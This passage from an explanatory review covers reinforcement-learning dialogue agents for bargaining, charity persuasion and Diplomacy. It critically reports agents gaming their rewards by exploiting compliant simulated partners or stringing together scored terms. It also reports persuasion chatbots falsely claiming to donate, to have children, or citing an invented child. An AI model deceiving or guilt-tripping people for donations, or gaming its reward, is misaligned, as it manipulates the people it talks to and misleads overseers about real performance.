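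### Tests with people

He and colleagues tested these six policies along with the two supervised models and a hybrid. The hybrid learned from the recordings which type of act usually comes next, but used hand-written rules for prices. Its counter-offers were halfway between the two sides' latest prices. It rejected any formal offer worse than its bottom line and accepted the rest.

Workers on Mechanical Turk each bargained with one of the nine systems or with another worker. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. In the table, utility is the average over completed deals. The last column, which He and colleagues don't report, gives the average when each failed negotiation is included as −1.

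| Policy | Human-likeness | Turns | Agreement | Utility per deal | Average utility with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 10.2 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Supervised, words | 3.0 | 7.8 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Supervised, acts | 3.3 | 14.0 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Supervised, acts with price rules | 3.6 | 11.4 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 2.5 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
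| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 6.7 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| Fairness reward, words | 1.8 | 9.4 | 75% | −0.62 | −0.72 |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.0 | 7.1 | 68% | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| Length reward, words | 1.9 | 13.8 | 85% | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Length reward, acts | 3.0 | 11.8 | 40% | 0.89 | −0.24 |

The word-level policies ended up repeating a few sentences. Each policy's three most common sentences made up 81.6% of the output for the utility policy and all of it for the other two. The utility policy almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. The length policy, as the buyer of a fitness tracker, kept telling the seller that the tracker was "in good condition condition".

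The act-level policies had an advantage because they reused sentences written by people, while the word-level policies wrote their own. But this alone did not make them sound much more human, since the two supervised models had similar ratings. The large gap appeared only after reinforcement learning, which could change the wording of the word-level policies but not of the act-level ones.

He and colleagues also deliberately left out the interleaved supervised updates, a common safeguard, when they trained the word-level policies on Deal or No Deal, and they describe none for Craigslist. In their test, the word-level utility policy reached agreement with people in 33% of Deal or No Deal negotiations, compared with 67.3% for the version that Lewis and colleagues trained with those updates. The two tests used different workers, so the missing updates may not explain the whole difference.

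### Good deals, poor average

With the utility reward, the act-level policy got its full target price whenever it made a deal. But it made a deal in only 22% of negotiations, so its average reward was

0.22 × 1.00 + 0.78 × (−1) = −0.56

The supervised act-level model averaged −0.11 and the version with price rules −0.08. Reinforcement learning therefore made the policy do much worse with people on the measure it was trained to maximise. The policy trained with reinforcement learning would have needed an agreement rate of about 45% to match the supervised model.

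The word-level policy, trained with the same reward, improved from −0.49 to −0.38, so it also beat the act-level policy. He et al. say their act-level policies optimise their goals while remaining human-like, but for utility this is true only if failed negotiations are excluded.

A seller with other buyers waiting might mind a failed negotiation less. With no penalty for failure, the stubborn act-level policy would average 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the price rules and 0.05 for the supervised model. It would fall behind the price rules if the penalty exceeded about 0.09, and behind the supervised model if it exceeded about 0.27. He et al. trained the policy with a penalty of 1.

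The paper doesn't report how many conversations each average is based on, so the small lead of the price rules over plain imitation may be chance. The damage from the utility reward is much larger. It also appeared on Deal or No Deal, where reinforcement learning lowered the act-level policy's score with people from 5.2 points to 3.3 and its agreement rate from 67% to 38%.

### Stubbornness, waiting and stalling

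The act-level utility policy learned to keep repeating the same offer. The fairness policy aimed for the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target. When it played the seller, it couldn't calculate the midpoint because the buyer's target was private, so it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price.

This was a sensible tactic, but nothing indicates that it made deals fairer. The fairness policy's average deal was 0.28 below the midpoint, while the supervised model's was within 0.06 of it. The published fairness scores don't settle whether the policy was fairer. In every Craigslist row, the score is exactly −2 times the absolute value of the average utility, which suggests that He and colleagues calculated the scores from the averages. A policy that alternated between excellent and terrible deals could then score as perfectly fair.

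The length policy learned to ask questions and to put off the formal offer, even after both sides had agreed on a price. When it was the buyer, 42.4% of its messages were questions, compared with 30.2% for the other models. It was also nearly as stubborn as the utility policy, probably because an agreement ends the conversation. In one chat about a $60 fitness tracker, it asked how old the tracker was and whether it worked, then suggested $36 three times. The seller refused each time, then rejected its formal offer of $36.

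The length policy's conversations with people averaged 11.8 turns, fewer than the supervised model's 14.0. On Deal or No Deal, however, the same reward lengthened conversations from 7.0 turns to 11.0. Because the length policy haggled so hard, its utility averaged −0.24, well above that of the policy He and colleagues trained for utility.

### A partner that gives in

With the utility reward, insisting on the target price earns 1 if the partner gives in and −1 if the partner leaves, so it beats a guaranteed deal at the midpoint only if the partner gives in more than half the time. He and colleagues blame their simulated partner for giving in more readily than people do. Chawla and colleagues later used a less compliant partner, and their results support this explanation.

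Choosing among dialogue acts keeps the sentences intact, but it doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a compliant partner. The policy can do this just as well with the *insist* act as with a repeated sentence.

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, used seven kinds of simulated partner on the same task. The most aggressive held its price until the end, the most cooperative gradually gave way, and each kind had its own style of language. Their system guesses which kind it is facing, predicts how that partner would answer each possible act, and estimates the value V(a) of the position that would follow. It then combines this with the policy from reinforcement learning:

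π(a) ∝ π_RL(a) × exp(V(a) / β)

The temperature β, which they set to 0.05, controls how much the predicted values affect the choice of dialogue act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original policy assigns probability 0.7 to insisting and 0.3 to countering, and that their predicted values are 0.2 and 0.3. The difference of 0.1 multiplies the relative weight of countering by exp(2), or about 7.4, and raises its probability to about 0.76.

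Against a mixture of all seven partners, the agreement rate rose from 47% with reinforcement learning alone to 56%, and the average reward from 0.00 to 0.16. Most of the improvement came from easy opponents. Agreement rose from 57% to 88% with the cooperative partner but only from 42% to 44% with a competitive one. The system also kept nearly all the available gain when bargaining with the cooperative partner, so recognising a generous opponent did not make it more generous. Yang, Chen and Narasimhan wrote the rules for all seven partners and didn't test the system with people.

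### Learning the acts from data

Someone has to define dialogue acts for each new task and write a parser that recognises them. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) trained a network to learn its own acts instead. These are called latent acts because they are not labelled in the data.

The network has an encoder, which reads the conversation and chooses a code *z*, and a decoder, which turns the code into a sentence. In the best version for Deal or No Deal, each code has ten symbols with 20 possible values each, giving about ten trillion combinations. In the supervised stage, both parts learn together to reproduce human replies. Reinforcement learning then changes only the encoder, applying the usual policy-gradient update to codes instead of words. The policy now makes one choice per turn instead of one per word,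 which in a typical Deal or No Deal conversation is about three choices for each side instead of about 25. With fewer choices, it is easier to work out which ones led to a good deal.

The supervised loss needs an extra term that penalises the encoder for concentrating its probability on a few codes. Without this term, the final reward was 4.23 instead of 7.27. Zhao and colleagues explain that the encoder then started reinforcement learning with too little randomness to explore, just as a seller who almost never insists can hardly learn whether insisting works.

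They compared a policy over latent acts with a word-level policy that did have interleaved supervised updates, one for every four reinforcement-learning updates. Both policies negotiated with the same simulated partner.

| Policy | Perplexity | Reward | Agreement | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, supervised | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Latent acts, supervised | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
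| Words, after reinforcement learning | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent acts, after reinforcement learning | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level policy earned slightly more, but used only five different replies across all the test problems. In one conversation it said "I need the hat and ball" three times, until the partner gave up the hat. Interleaved updates therefore don't always prevent the collapse that He and colleagues saw without them.

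The latent-act policy kept its language much closer to the human data and used a wider range of replies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it found new strategies instead of exploiting the partner's weakness, but their evidence for this is less convincing. In one of their sample conversations, the policy asks for the hat and all the balls, the partner refuses, and the policy repeats the demand in different words, which the partner then accepts. The policy's high reward and agreement rate came from negotiating with the same compliant partner, and Zhao and colleagues did not test it with people.

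The gain in language quality was clearer on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about trains, hotels and other tourist services. Both policies reached a success rate of about 79%, but the word-level policy did so by stringing together the names of details the scoring program required, such as train numbers and days. This is reward gaming, or scoring highly on the reward as written while failing at what it was meant to measure. The word-level policy's perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11, while the latent-act policy's rose from 4.05 to 5.22.

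Yarats and Lewis tested their latent codes with people and found a modest benefit. After reinforcement learning, the policy with codes scored 6.26 points in Deal or No Deal, compared with 6.01 for the word-level policy, and people rated its language 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.52. In 1,000 simulated dialogues, however, the system with codes contradicted itself within a message 23 times, compared with 11 for a similar system without them. Such a message might both ask for the hat and offer it.

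The greater loss is control, because a developer can read *counter(245)* and write a rule that changes the price, but can't easily do this with a string of ten unlabelled symbols. The best system in He and colleagues' tests depended on such rules.

### Acts and large language models

Researchers have since applied both approaches to large language models. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024) presents a method that learns latent acts from unlabelled conversations and uses them to guide a language model's replies. The method trains only on these conversations, which avoids the compliant simulated partner. However, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that methods that replace words with latent actions have so far worked only with models of moderate size.

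Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, return to readable acts. Their model picks from a labelled menu of actions without writing any text. They also give a mathematical reason for training the choice of action separately. When a model writes a reply that carries out an action, the direction of the policy-gradient update has two parts:

∇ log π(reply) = ∇ log π(action) + ∇ log π(wording | action)

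If the reward depends only on the action, the wording part of the update averages to zero, so leaving it out removes some of the noise without changing the average update.

This condition holds for a software agent whose environment executes only the chosen action, and for a negotiating policy that trains with a partner that receives only dialogue acts. It may well fail with a person, who can react differently to a polite and a blunt request for the same $245. An act-level policy then cannot learn which wording works better unless the designer includes that difference in the act.

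## Asking for a donation to charity

The obvious reward for a program that asks people to give to charity is the amount they give, but this requires real people, because a simulated donor has no money to give up. Researchers have therefore often built the reward from classifiers, programs that label a reply as, for example, repetitive or an emotional appeal. Such rewards can train a policy to sound like a human fundraiser, but they don't measure whether it raises money.

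### Conversations about Save the Children

Most of this research uses 1,017 conversations that Wang, Shi and colleagues collected from Mechanical Turk workers for *Persuasion for Good* (2019). In each conversation, one worker, chosen at random, tried to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. The persuaders received persuasion tips with example sentences, while the potential donors knew only that they would discuss a charity. Afterwards, both workers privately chose how much to donate, up to their full pay.

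Of the potential donors, 545 (54%) gave something. The amounts are less reliable than the number of people who gave. Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35, but *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) reports $2.17 for the same conversations. Later papers report that workers earned $2, which is less than the second average, so some of the recorded amounts are probably impossible.

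Agreeing to donate also did not reliably lead to donating. Of 236 people who agreed during the conversation, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. A policy trained to get people to agree could therefore produce many promises that people don't keep.

### Which appeals went with giving

Wang and colleagues labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations with ten strategies. Three are kinds of question, such as whether the person has heard of the charity. The other seven are appeals:

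- **Logical appeal:** giving reasons and evidence that a donation will help
- **Emotional appeal:** arousing empathy, anger or guilt, or telling a moving story
- **Credibility appeal:** citing the charity's record or its website
- **Foot-in-the-door:** starting with a small request
- **Self-modelling:** saying that one will donate too
- **Personal story:** describing someone's experience of giving or of being helped
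- **Donation information:** explaining how to donate

Only donation information had a statistically significant association with giving. It may not have caused the giving, since people who already intended to donate were probably more likely to ask how. Emotional appeals had no significant effect overall.

Petrova and colleagues had three language models relabel all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns, using 41 narrower strategies in 11 categories. The categories a persuader used barely helped to predict whether the other person gave, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.015 on a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. Adding how positive and interested the potential donor sounded raised the pseudo-R² to 0.082.

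Two narrower strategies stood out. When the persuader tried to make the other person feel guilty, 32.7% of people donated, compared with 56.0% otherwise. When the persuader used reciprocity, for example by offering to match a donation, 72.2% donated, compared with 52.2% otherwise. But persuaders may have turned to guilt because they were already failing. The donation rate was 45.9% when the first guilt appeal came early in the conversation and 15.6% when it came late. Similarly, an offer to match a donation may come after the other person has agreed to give.

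These results suggest that the number of strategies a policy uses is a poor measure of how well it persuades. They don't show that the choice of strategy is unimportant, because the typical persuader used four or five strategies and the analysis mostly recorded whether each one appeared, not when or in what order. The labels were also noisy, since the three models agreed on the exact strategy for only 34% of turns.

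### Training without a simulated donor

Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, nevertheless included a bonus for using a strategy in their reward. Like Georgila, Nelson and Traum, they thought that a good simulated partner would be as hard to build as the policy, so they trained on the recorded conversations instead. Their starting point was a word-level policy, a GPT-2 language model already trained to imitate those conversations. The training then works as follows:

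1. Take a recorded conversation and go to one of the persuader's turns.
2. Have the policy write ten candidate replies.
3. Label each candidate and give it the matching reward.
4. Continue the conversation with what the human persuader really said, and repeat for the next turn.
5. At the end of the conversation, update the policy with PPO and a KL penalty.

Step 4 removes the need for a simulated donor, because nobody has to answer the candidates. The human reply serves as a demonstration and receives the highest reward.

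| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| The human persuader's reply | 10 |
| Acceptable candidate that uses a strategy | 3 |
| Acceptable candidate without a strategy | 2 |
| Repetitive or inconsistent candidate | −2 |

Replies of more than 50 tokens (words or parts of words) also lose 3 points. To detect repetition, the system divides the number of distinct words a candidate shares with an earlier sentence by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A result of 0.5 or more usually counts as repetition, unless the person has asked to hear something again. To detect inconsistency, it keeps a short profile of each speaker. For example, if the profile shows that the person doesn't want to donate, a candidate that thanks them for their donation is inconsistent.

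Suppose that five of the ten candidates use a strategy, three are acceptable without one, and two are repetitive or inconsistent. Including the human reply, the average reward is 27/11, or about 2.45. Shi and colleagues normalise the rewards before each update, which usually involves subtracting the average. The human reply then scores 7.55, a candidate with a strategy 0.55, one without a strategy −0.45, and a repetitive or inconsistent one −4.45. The method is therefore mostly imitation plus a penalty for obvious mistakes, and the strategy bonus has little influence.

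Shi and colleagues justify this bonus by saying that Wang and colleagues found strategies such as emotional appeals effective, but that study found no significant overall effect for emotional appeals. These appeals include attempts to make someone feel guilty, which can therefore earn the bonus too.

The method also can't teach the policy to plan. The recorded conversation always continues with the human reply, so a candidate doesn't affect the later turns. The policy can't learn, for example, that asking about someone's children now makes a later request more successful.

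The finished system adds a filter and a classifier called the response imitator. At each turn, the system writes ten candidate replies, the filter removes repetitive and inconsistent ones, and the classifier chooses among the rest. The classifier learned from one expert, who spent three hours marking 1,077 candidate replies as acceptable or not.

Shi and colleagues first tried rewarding replies that the imitator classified as acceptable. The imitator was only 79.4% accurate and was biased towards common sentences, so the policy gamed the reward by producing common sentences all the time, despite the KL penalty. They then removed the imitator from the reward and used it only to choose replies.

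### More money without reinforcement learning

Each version of the system talked to 50 Mechanical Turk workers, who could donate up to $2 of their pay.

| System | Average donation | Share who donated | Rated persuasiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | $0.33 | 50% | 2.33 |
| Supervised model with filter | $0.38 | 57% | 2.73 |
| Supervised model with filter and imitator | $0.62 | 72% | 2.72 |
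| The same, after reinforcement learning | $0.53 | 61% | 2.98 |

Shi and colleagues' full system raised more money than the supervised model, which is the comparison they emphasise, but it raised even more without reinforcement learning. This second difference could be due to chance, since a gap of at least 11 percentage points in the share who donated would appear about one time in four if the two versions were equally good. Still, the test provides no evidence that reinforcement learning helped to raise money. The largest gain came from adding the imitator, which required three hours of an expert's time.

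Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because Shi and colleagues trained on only 35 conversations, and the policy predicted unseen human text best after seven. The share of candidates that used a strategy was 51.2% with reinforcement learning and 49.6% without it.

People rated the version with reinforcement learning as more persuasive, even though fewer of them donated. Chance may also have affected the ratings, but the mismatch shows why a persuasiveness rating can't replace a record of donations.

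The full system also raised more than the human persuaders' average of $0.35, but the comparison is weak because at least some of the human persuaders may have been asking for part of a much smaller sum. In a sample conversation that Wang and colleagues published, both workers agree to donate their "full reward" of $0.30 each.

Some of the strategies also almost inevitably produce false statements when a program uses them. In one conversation, the full system said that it donated to Save the Children itself. After the user had pledged $1, it added that it had a daughter and knew what it was like to go to bed hungry. Shi and colleagues present these lines as examples of self-modelling and personal story, both of which earn the strategy bonus. Their inconsistency detector checks for contradictions with earlier statements, so it doesn't penalise a consistent lie. The researchers told users only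 at the end of the conversation that they had been talking to a chatbot.

### Four rewards and no measure of persuasion

In *Empathetic Persuasion*, Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022) wanted the persuader to show empathy as well. They started from the same kind of supervised model and also trained on recorded conversations rather than with a simulated donor, but scored two candidates per turn instead of ten. Each candidate's reward is a weighted sum of four scores.

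| Score | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.10 | Words shared with the persuader's previous message |
| Consistency | 0.10 | Similarity to the human persuader's reply |
| Emotion | 0.55 | Whether the candidate expresses the same emotion as the human reply |
| Persuasion | 0.25 | Whether the candidate uses the same strategy as the human reply |

(As printed, the formula rewards repetition instead of penalising it, which is presumably a mistake in the paper.)

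The emotion and persuasion scores come from two classifiers. If a classifier assigns probability p to the human reply's label, the candidate scores

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

A candidate with p = 0.9 scores 0.7, and one with p = 0.5 scores −0.5. The emotion classifier, which distinguishes 23 emotions, was right only 58% of the time, and the strategy classifier only 73%.

None of the four scores measures persuasion. The persuasion score measures only whether the candidate uses the same strategy as the human persuader at that point in the conversation, even if the strategy failed. In 46% of the recorded conversations, the other person gave nothing. If a human persuader drove someone away with an appeal to guilt, a candidate would still get a high score for making the same kind of appeal. The emotion score has a similar weakness, because it compares the candidate's emotion with the human persuader's,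 not with how the potential donor feels. The reward for the camera salesman of 2014, by contrast, included a prediction of whether the customer would buy.

Samad and colleagues chose the weights that gave the lowest perplexity, so even the balance between the scores depended on how well the model predicted human text. Perplexity varied little, from 11.25 to 11.32, across all the combinations they tried.

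Twenty people then talked to the system and agreed to donate in 68% of the conversations. Samad and colleagues compare this with 61% for Shi and colleagues' full system and 50% for the supervised model. All their ratings for these two systems are identical to those Shi and colleagues published, so they almost certainly come from the earlier test, with different people. They also leave out the version without reinforcement learning, which had persuaded 72% to donate. Samad and colleagues don't report donation amounts or whether people gave real money, so their test can't show that rewarding empathy increased donations.

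Other researchers have added more scores. The survey *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) describes a donation system that uses five scores, which measure persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and repetition.

### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the size of the donation as the reward. They trained their agent by offline reinforcement learning, or learning from fixed recordings, as Henderson and colleagues did with flight bookings. But many of the human persuaders were not very skilled, so the recordings lacked many of the best moves.

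Hong and colleagues therefore added better moves to the data. They reasoned that a language model can more easily see what a persuader should have said after reading how the conversation turned out. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads a complete conversation and suggests better replies for three of the persuader's turns. The method picks one of these at random.
2. Another copy of GPT-3.5, trained on 100 of the recorded conversations, writes the rest of the conversation for both speakers.
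3. GPT-3.5 reads the result and reports how much the person agreed to donate. The method discards unfinished conversations.
4. A smaller language model, with 7 billion parameters, trains on the original and rewritten conversations together, about five times as many as in the original set.

In one recording, the persuader said that any amount would help. GPT-3.5 suggested proposing $1 instead, because it could buy a child a meal. In the rewritten conversation, the person agrees, and the reward is 1.

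Hong and colleagues found that language models without extra training wrote donors who were too agreeable, so they trained the copy in step 2. They also trained a "hard" version on the quarter of conversations that raised the least money, and sometimes used it to write the ending.

The offline training estimates V(s), the donation to expect from the conversation so far, and Q(s, a), the donation to expect after adding the word *a*. The final policy is

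π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(α (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where π₀ is a supervised model trained on the same data and α controls how much the estimated values affect the choice of words. If a word is very improbable under π₀, it needs a much higher estimated value to become likely. This guards against the unreliable estimates that misled Henderson and colleagues' first policy.

Offline reinforcement learning can also combine the good parts of different conversations. One persuader may build rapport but never ask clearly for money, while another may begin badly but recover well from a refusal. Imitating only the most successful conversations might discard both, but offline reinforcement learning can assign high value to the good part of each.

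Fifteen people talked to the resulting agents and could keep whatever they didn't donate, up to $2. Hong and colleagues also ran 400 conversations per agent with GPT-3.5 playing the donor.

| Agent | Average donation, people | Average donation, simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best recorded conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Imitation of the best conversations after rewriting | $0.35 | $0.51 |
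| GPT-3.5 prompted to choose a strategy each turn | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 prompted to search ahead | $0.42 | $0.35 |
| Offline RL on conversations GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Offline RL on recorded and rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The donation results give only weak support to Hong and colleagues' claim that their approach greatly outperforms existing agents in the user study. Their agent led the next best by 5 cents, but the donations it obtained had a standard deviation of $0.75. Even if each agent had 45 conversations (three with each person), that lead would be only a third of its standard error.

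The comparison with the agent that imitated the rewritten conversations is more informative, because both agents learned from the same enlarged collection. Reinforcement learning led by 22 cents, or about 1.6 standard errors, which is encouraging but could be chance, especially since the same few people supplied all the conversations.

The agent's lead with simulated donors is too large to be chance. Hong and colleagues attribute it to the agent's skill with reluctant people, because they told GPT-3.5, which played the donors, to be unfriendly or sceptical in half of these conversations. In one example, a person calls donations a waste of money, and the agent concedes that some charities spend badly before defending this one. Other agents gave up or told another sad story. However, during training GPT-3.5 had also suggested the better replies and written the donors' answers to them. The agent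 may therefore have learned what persuades GPT-3.5, which would explain why its lead was much smaller with people.

Rewarding the donation itself also doesn't discourage lying, because each extra dollar donated raises the reward by a dollar, even if a false claim persuaded the donor. One of GPT-3.5's suggested improvements mentioned a boy in Syria named Ahmad, apparently invented, who could now go to school safely. The trained agent told one person that it had children of its own.

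### Estimating the donor's personality

Different people may respond to different appeals. The workers in Wang and colleagues' study answered questions about their personality and values before their conversations, and more agreeable people were more likely to donate. Emotional appeals were associated with more giving among extroverts, though not overall. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into such combinations. They tested 50 pairings of a personality trait with a strategy, and at least six looked significant, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone.

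*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) presents a policy that can adapt to these differences. This act-level policy chooses among 27 strategies, and a separate component finds a suitable sentence in the recorded conversations or, if none fits well, has a language model write one. The language model Mistral plays the donor. After each exchange, a small network estimates the donor's personality and background as a list of 81 numbers, which becomes part of the policy's state. The policy learns the value of each strategy by Q-learning, much as the camera salesman did.

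The reward combines three predictions:

r = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The printed formula has the change-of-mind score in place of agreement, which is evidently a misprint. The last term penalizes cases where someone agrees to donate and then doesn't, as 88 people did in the original data.

With these weights, the penalty is too small to cancel the reward for an empty promise. If each score runs from 0 to 1, the policy earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 when a person agrees and then gives nothing, but 0 when a person politely refuses throughout. The penalty would need a weight of more than 0.4 for the refusal to score higher. Zeng and colleagues also count declining during the conversation and then donating as a change of mind, so the penalty could apply even when the person donates.

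The larger problem is that the three predictions are poor. Zeng and colleagues trained the predictors on the recorded conversations. The predictors explained 15.5% of the variation in real donations, 6.3% of the variation in changes of mind and 1.5% of the variation in agreement. The result for agreement was not significantly better than zero, yet predicted agreement has 40% of the weight in the reward.

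Zeng and colleagues compared six versions of the policy, using three forms of the reward, each with and without the personality estimate. They ran 240 simulated conversations with each version.

- **Personality:** Versions with the estimate generally earned more total reward than those without it.
- **Change-of-mind penalty:** The version with the highest predicted donations used both the penalty and the personality estimate. A version with the estimate but no penalty came second. Including the penalty also went with fewer or smaller predicted changes of mind.
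- **Form of the agreement score:** Calculating agreement from the strategies often gave higher totals than calculating it from the sentences, but the best choice for donations depended on the rest of the reward.

Zeng and colleagues show these results as curves, without a margin of error, and didn't test any version with people. The outcomes are predictions from the same models that supplied the reward, so a policy that exploited those models' errors would appear more persuasive than it is.

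The benefit of the personality estimate is especially hard to interpret because the simulated donor never filled in a personality questionnaire, so the policy had no known personality to adapt to. The 81 numbers come from the latest exchange and may have helped simply by giving the policy more information about what the donor had just said.

The simulated donor also sometimes spoke as if it were the persuader. In Zeng and colleagues' sample conversation, the donor quickly agrees to give. But when the persuader asks how much, the donor asks whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today" and adds that this amount could feed five children for a month.

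## Negotiating in Diplomacy with a policy held close to human play

Most of the systems described so far first learn a policy by imitation, then move away from it through reinforcement learning. For the board game Diplomacy, researchers at Meta instead trained a model of human play once, then penalised departures from it throughout reinforcement learning and again during games.

In Diplomacy, seven players command European powers on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who takes 18 wins outright. If nobody does, each player's score in Meta's tests is proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. The scores add up to 100%, so the average is about 14.3%. In each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. Their agreements are not binding. A unit often needs support from another unit to advance,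 and the supporting unit can belong to another player, so making progress without allies is hard.

### Why practising alone is not enough

In a two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy can learn by playing itself. Certain self-play methods converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee does not hold when players can gain by cooperating, because many conventions may work equally well. For example, driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right if everyone does it. Cars that learned only from each other could settle on either side, and would be dangerous where people drive on the other.

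*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in the version of the game without messages, where players can communicate only through their moves. Its program, DORA, learned by self-play with no human data and was better than people at a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, one DORA did badly among six programs built from human data, but one of those programs did extremely badly among six DORAs. Each type of program had learned a way of playing that worked among others of its type.

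Starting self-play from an imitation policy trained with supervised learning helps only somewhat, because reinforcement learning can still move the policy away from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a program called DNVI this way in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* and found that it moved further from human play as training went on.

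### The anchored policy

The remedy is to keep the imitation policy as a fixed reference, called the anchor and written τ. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, look for the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the policy's choices. The second is the KL divergence, which is 0 when π and τ are identical and grows as π gives more probability to actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

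To find the best π, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one act to another. If π is already the best policy, no such move can raise the total, so every act must contribute equally at the margin. The marginal contribution of act *a* is

Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ

Setting this equal to the same constant for every act and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each act keeps its human probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value. If one act is better than another by exactly λ, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. An act that people never choose stays at zero, however valuable it looks. Hong and colleagues' donation agent used a formula of the same form.

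The formula gives the policies below for the television seller from the opening example. The three acts earned 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 from the simulated buyer. The last column again assumes that half of real buyers leave when the seller insists.

| Policy | Concede | Counter | Insist | Reward, simulated buyer | Reward, real buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
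| λ = 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| No penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The penalty limits the damage from a misleading simulator, but it discourages departures from imitation whether they help or hurt. Here, any departure makes the seller worse with real buyers. A penalised policy therefore still needs a realistic partner to train with, and Meta's researchers used the same formula to build one.

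### A partner that imitates people but blunders less

The value of a move in Diplomacy depends on what the other players do, and they are looking for good moves too. Jacob and colleagues' planning algorithm, piKL, assumes that every player follows an anchored policy. It repeatedly calculates the average value of each move against the other players' policies so far, puts those values into the formula, and adds the result to a running average.

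With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored about 1.4 times as much against imitation policies. With a milder penalty (λ = 0.001), it beat unpenalised search at both winning and predicting human play. Jacob and colleagues also tested penalised search in chess, where it raised the strongest imitation model they used from 53.2% to 54.3% accuracy in predicting the moves of players of the matching standard. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that good players plan ahead and that pure imitation misses some of that planning.

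The 2022 study built piKL into reinforcement learning to train a program called Diplodocus. On every turn of self-play, the algorithm computes policies for the players that are anchored to a fixed reference policy. One network learns to predict the computed policies, and another learns to predict the final scores that follow from them.

Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types, with the penalty weight λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001. The penalty therefore hardly restrains its choice among the moves it considers. Most of the benefit seems to come from better predictions of other people and better estimates of how the game will turn out.

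For comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues trained BRBot, which learned to play against a policy trained only to imitate people. The setup is essentially the same as in Deal or No Deal, where the learner bargained with a frozen imitation model.

| Program | How it practised | Score among other programs | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Self-play after imitation | 15% | Not tested |
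| BRBot | Against imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the penalty | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty | 28% | 27% |

The scores with people come from a 200-game tournament with 62 participants, in which each game had one program and six people. Diplodocus-High had the best rating of the 43 players with at least five games, and DORA came 32nd. The lead over BRBot in games among programs is far too large to be chance. In games with people, the lead is only 3 or 4 points and each score has a standard error of 4, so the tournament isn't enough to tell whether the anchored partner was better than the frozen one, though the evidence against self-play from scratch is stronger.

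### Planned moves as dialogue acts

Diplodocus could not exchange messages with other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) introduced Cicero, which plays the full game, including negotiation in English. Cicero writes its messages with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on 40,408 online games containing almost 13 million messages.

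The planner passes the language model an intent, which consists of the orders that Cicero plans to give and the orders it would like the recipient to give. If the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

An intent serves the same purpose as a dialogue act such as *counter(245)*, but it describes moves in the game rather than a type of utterance. The planner can't use it to specify a question, an explanation or a friendlier tone. The developers considered richer intents, but found them harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

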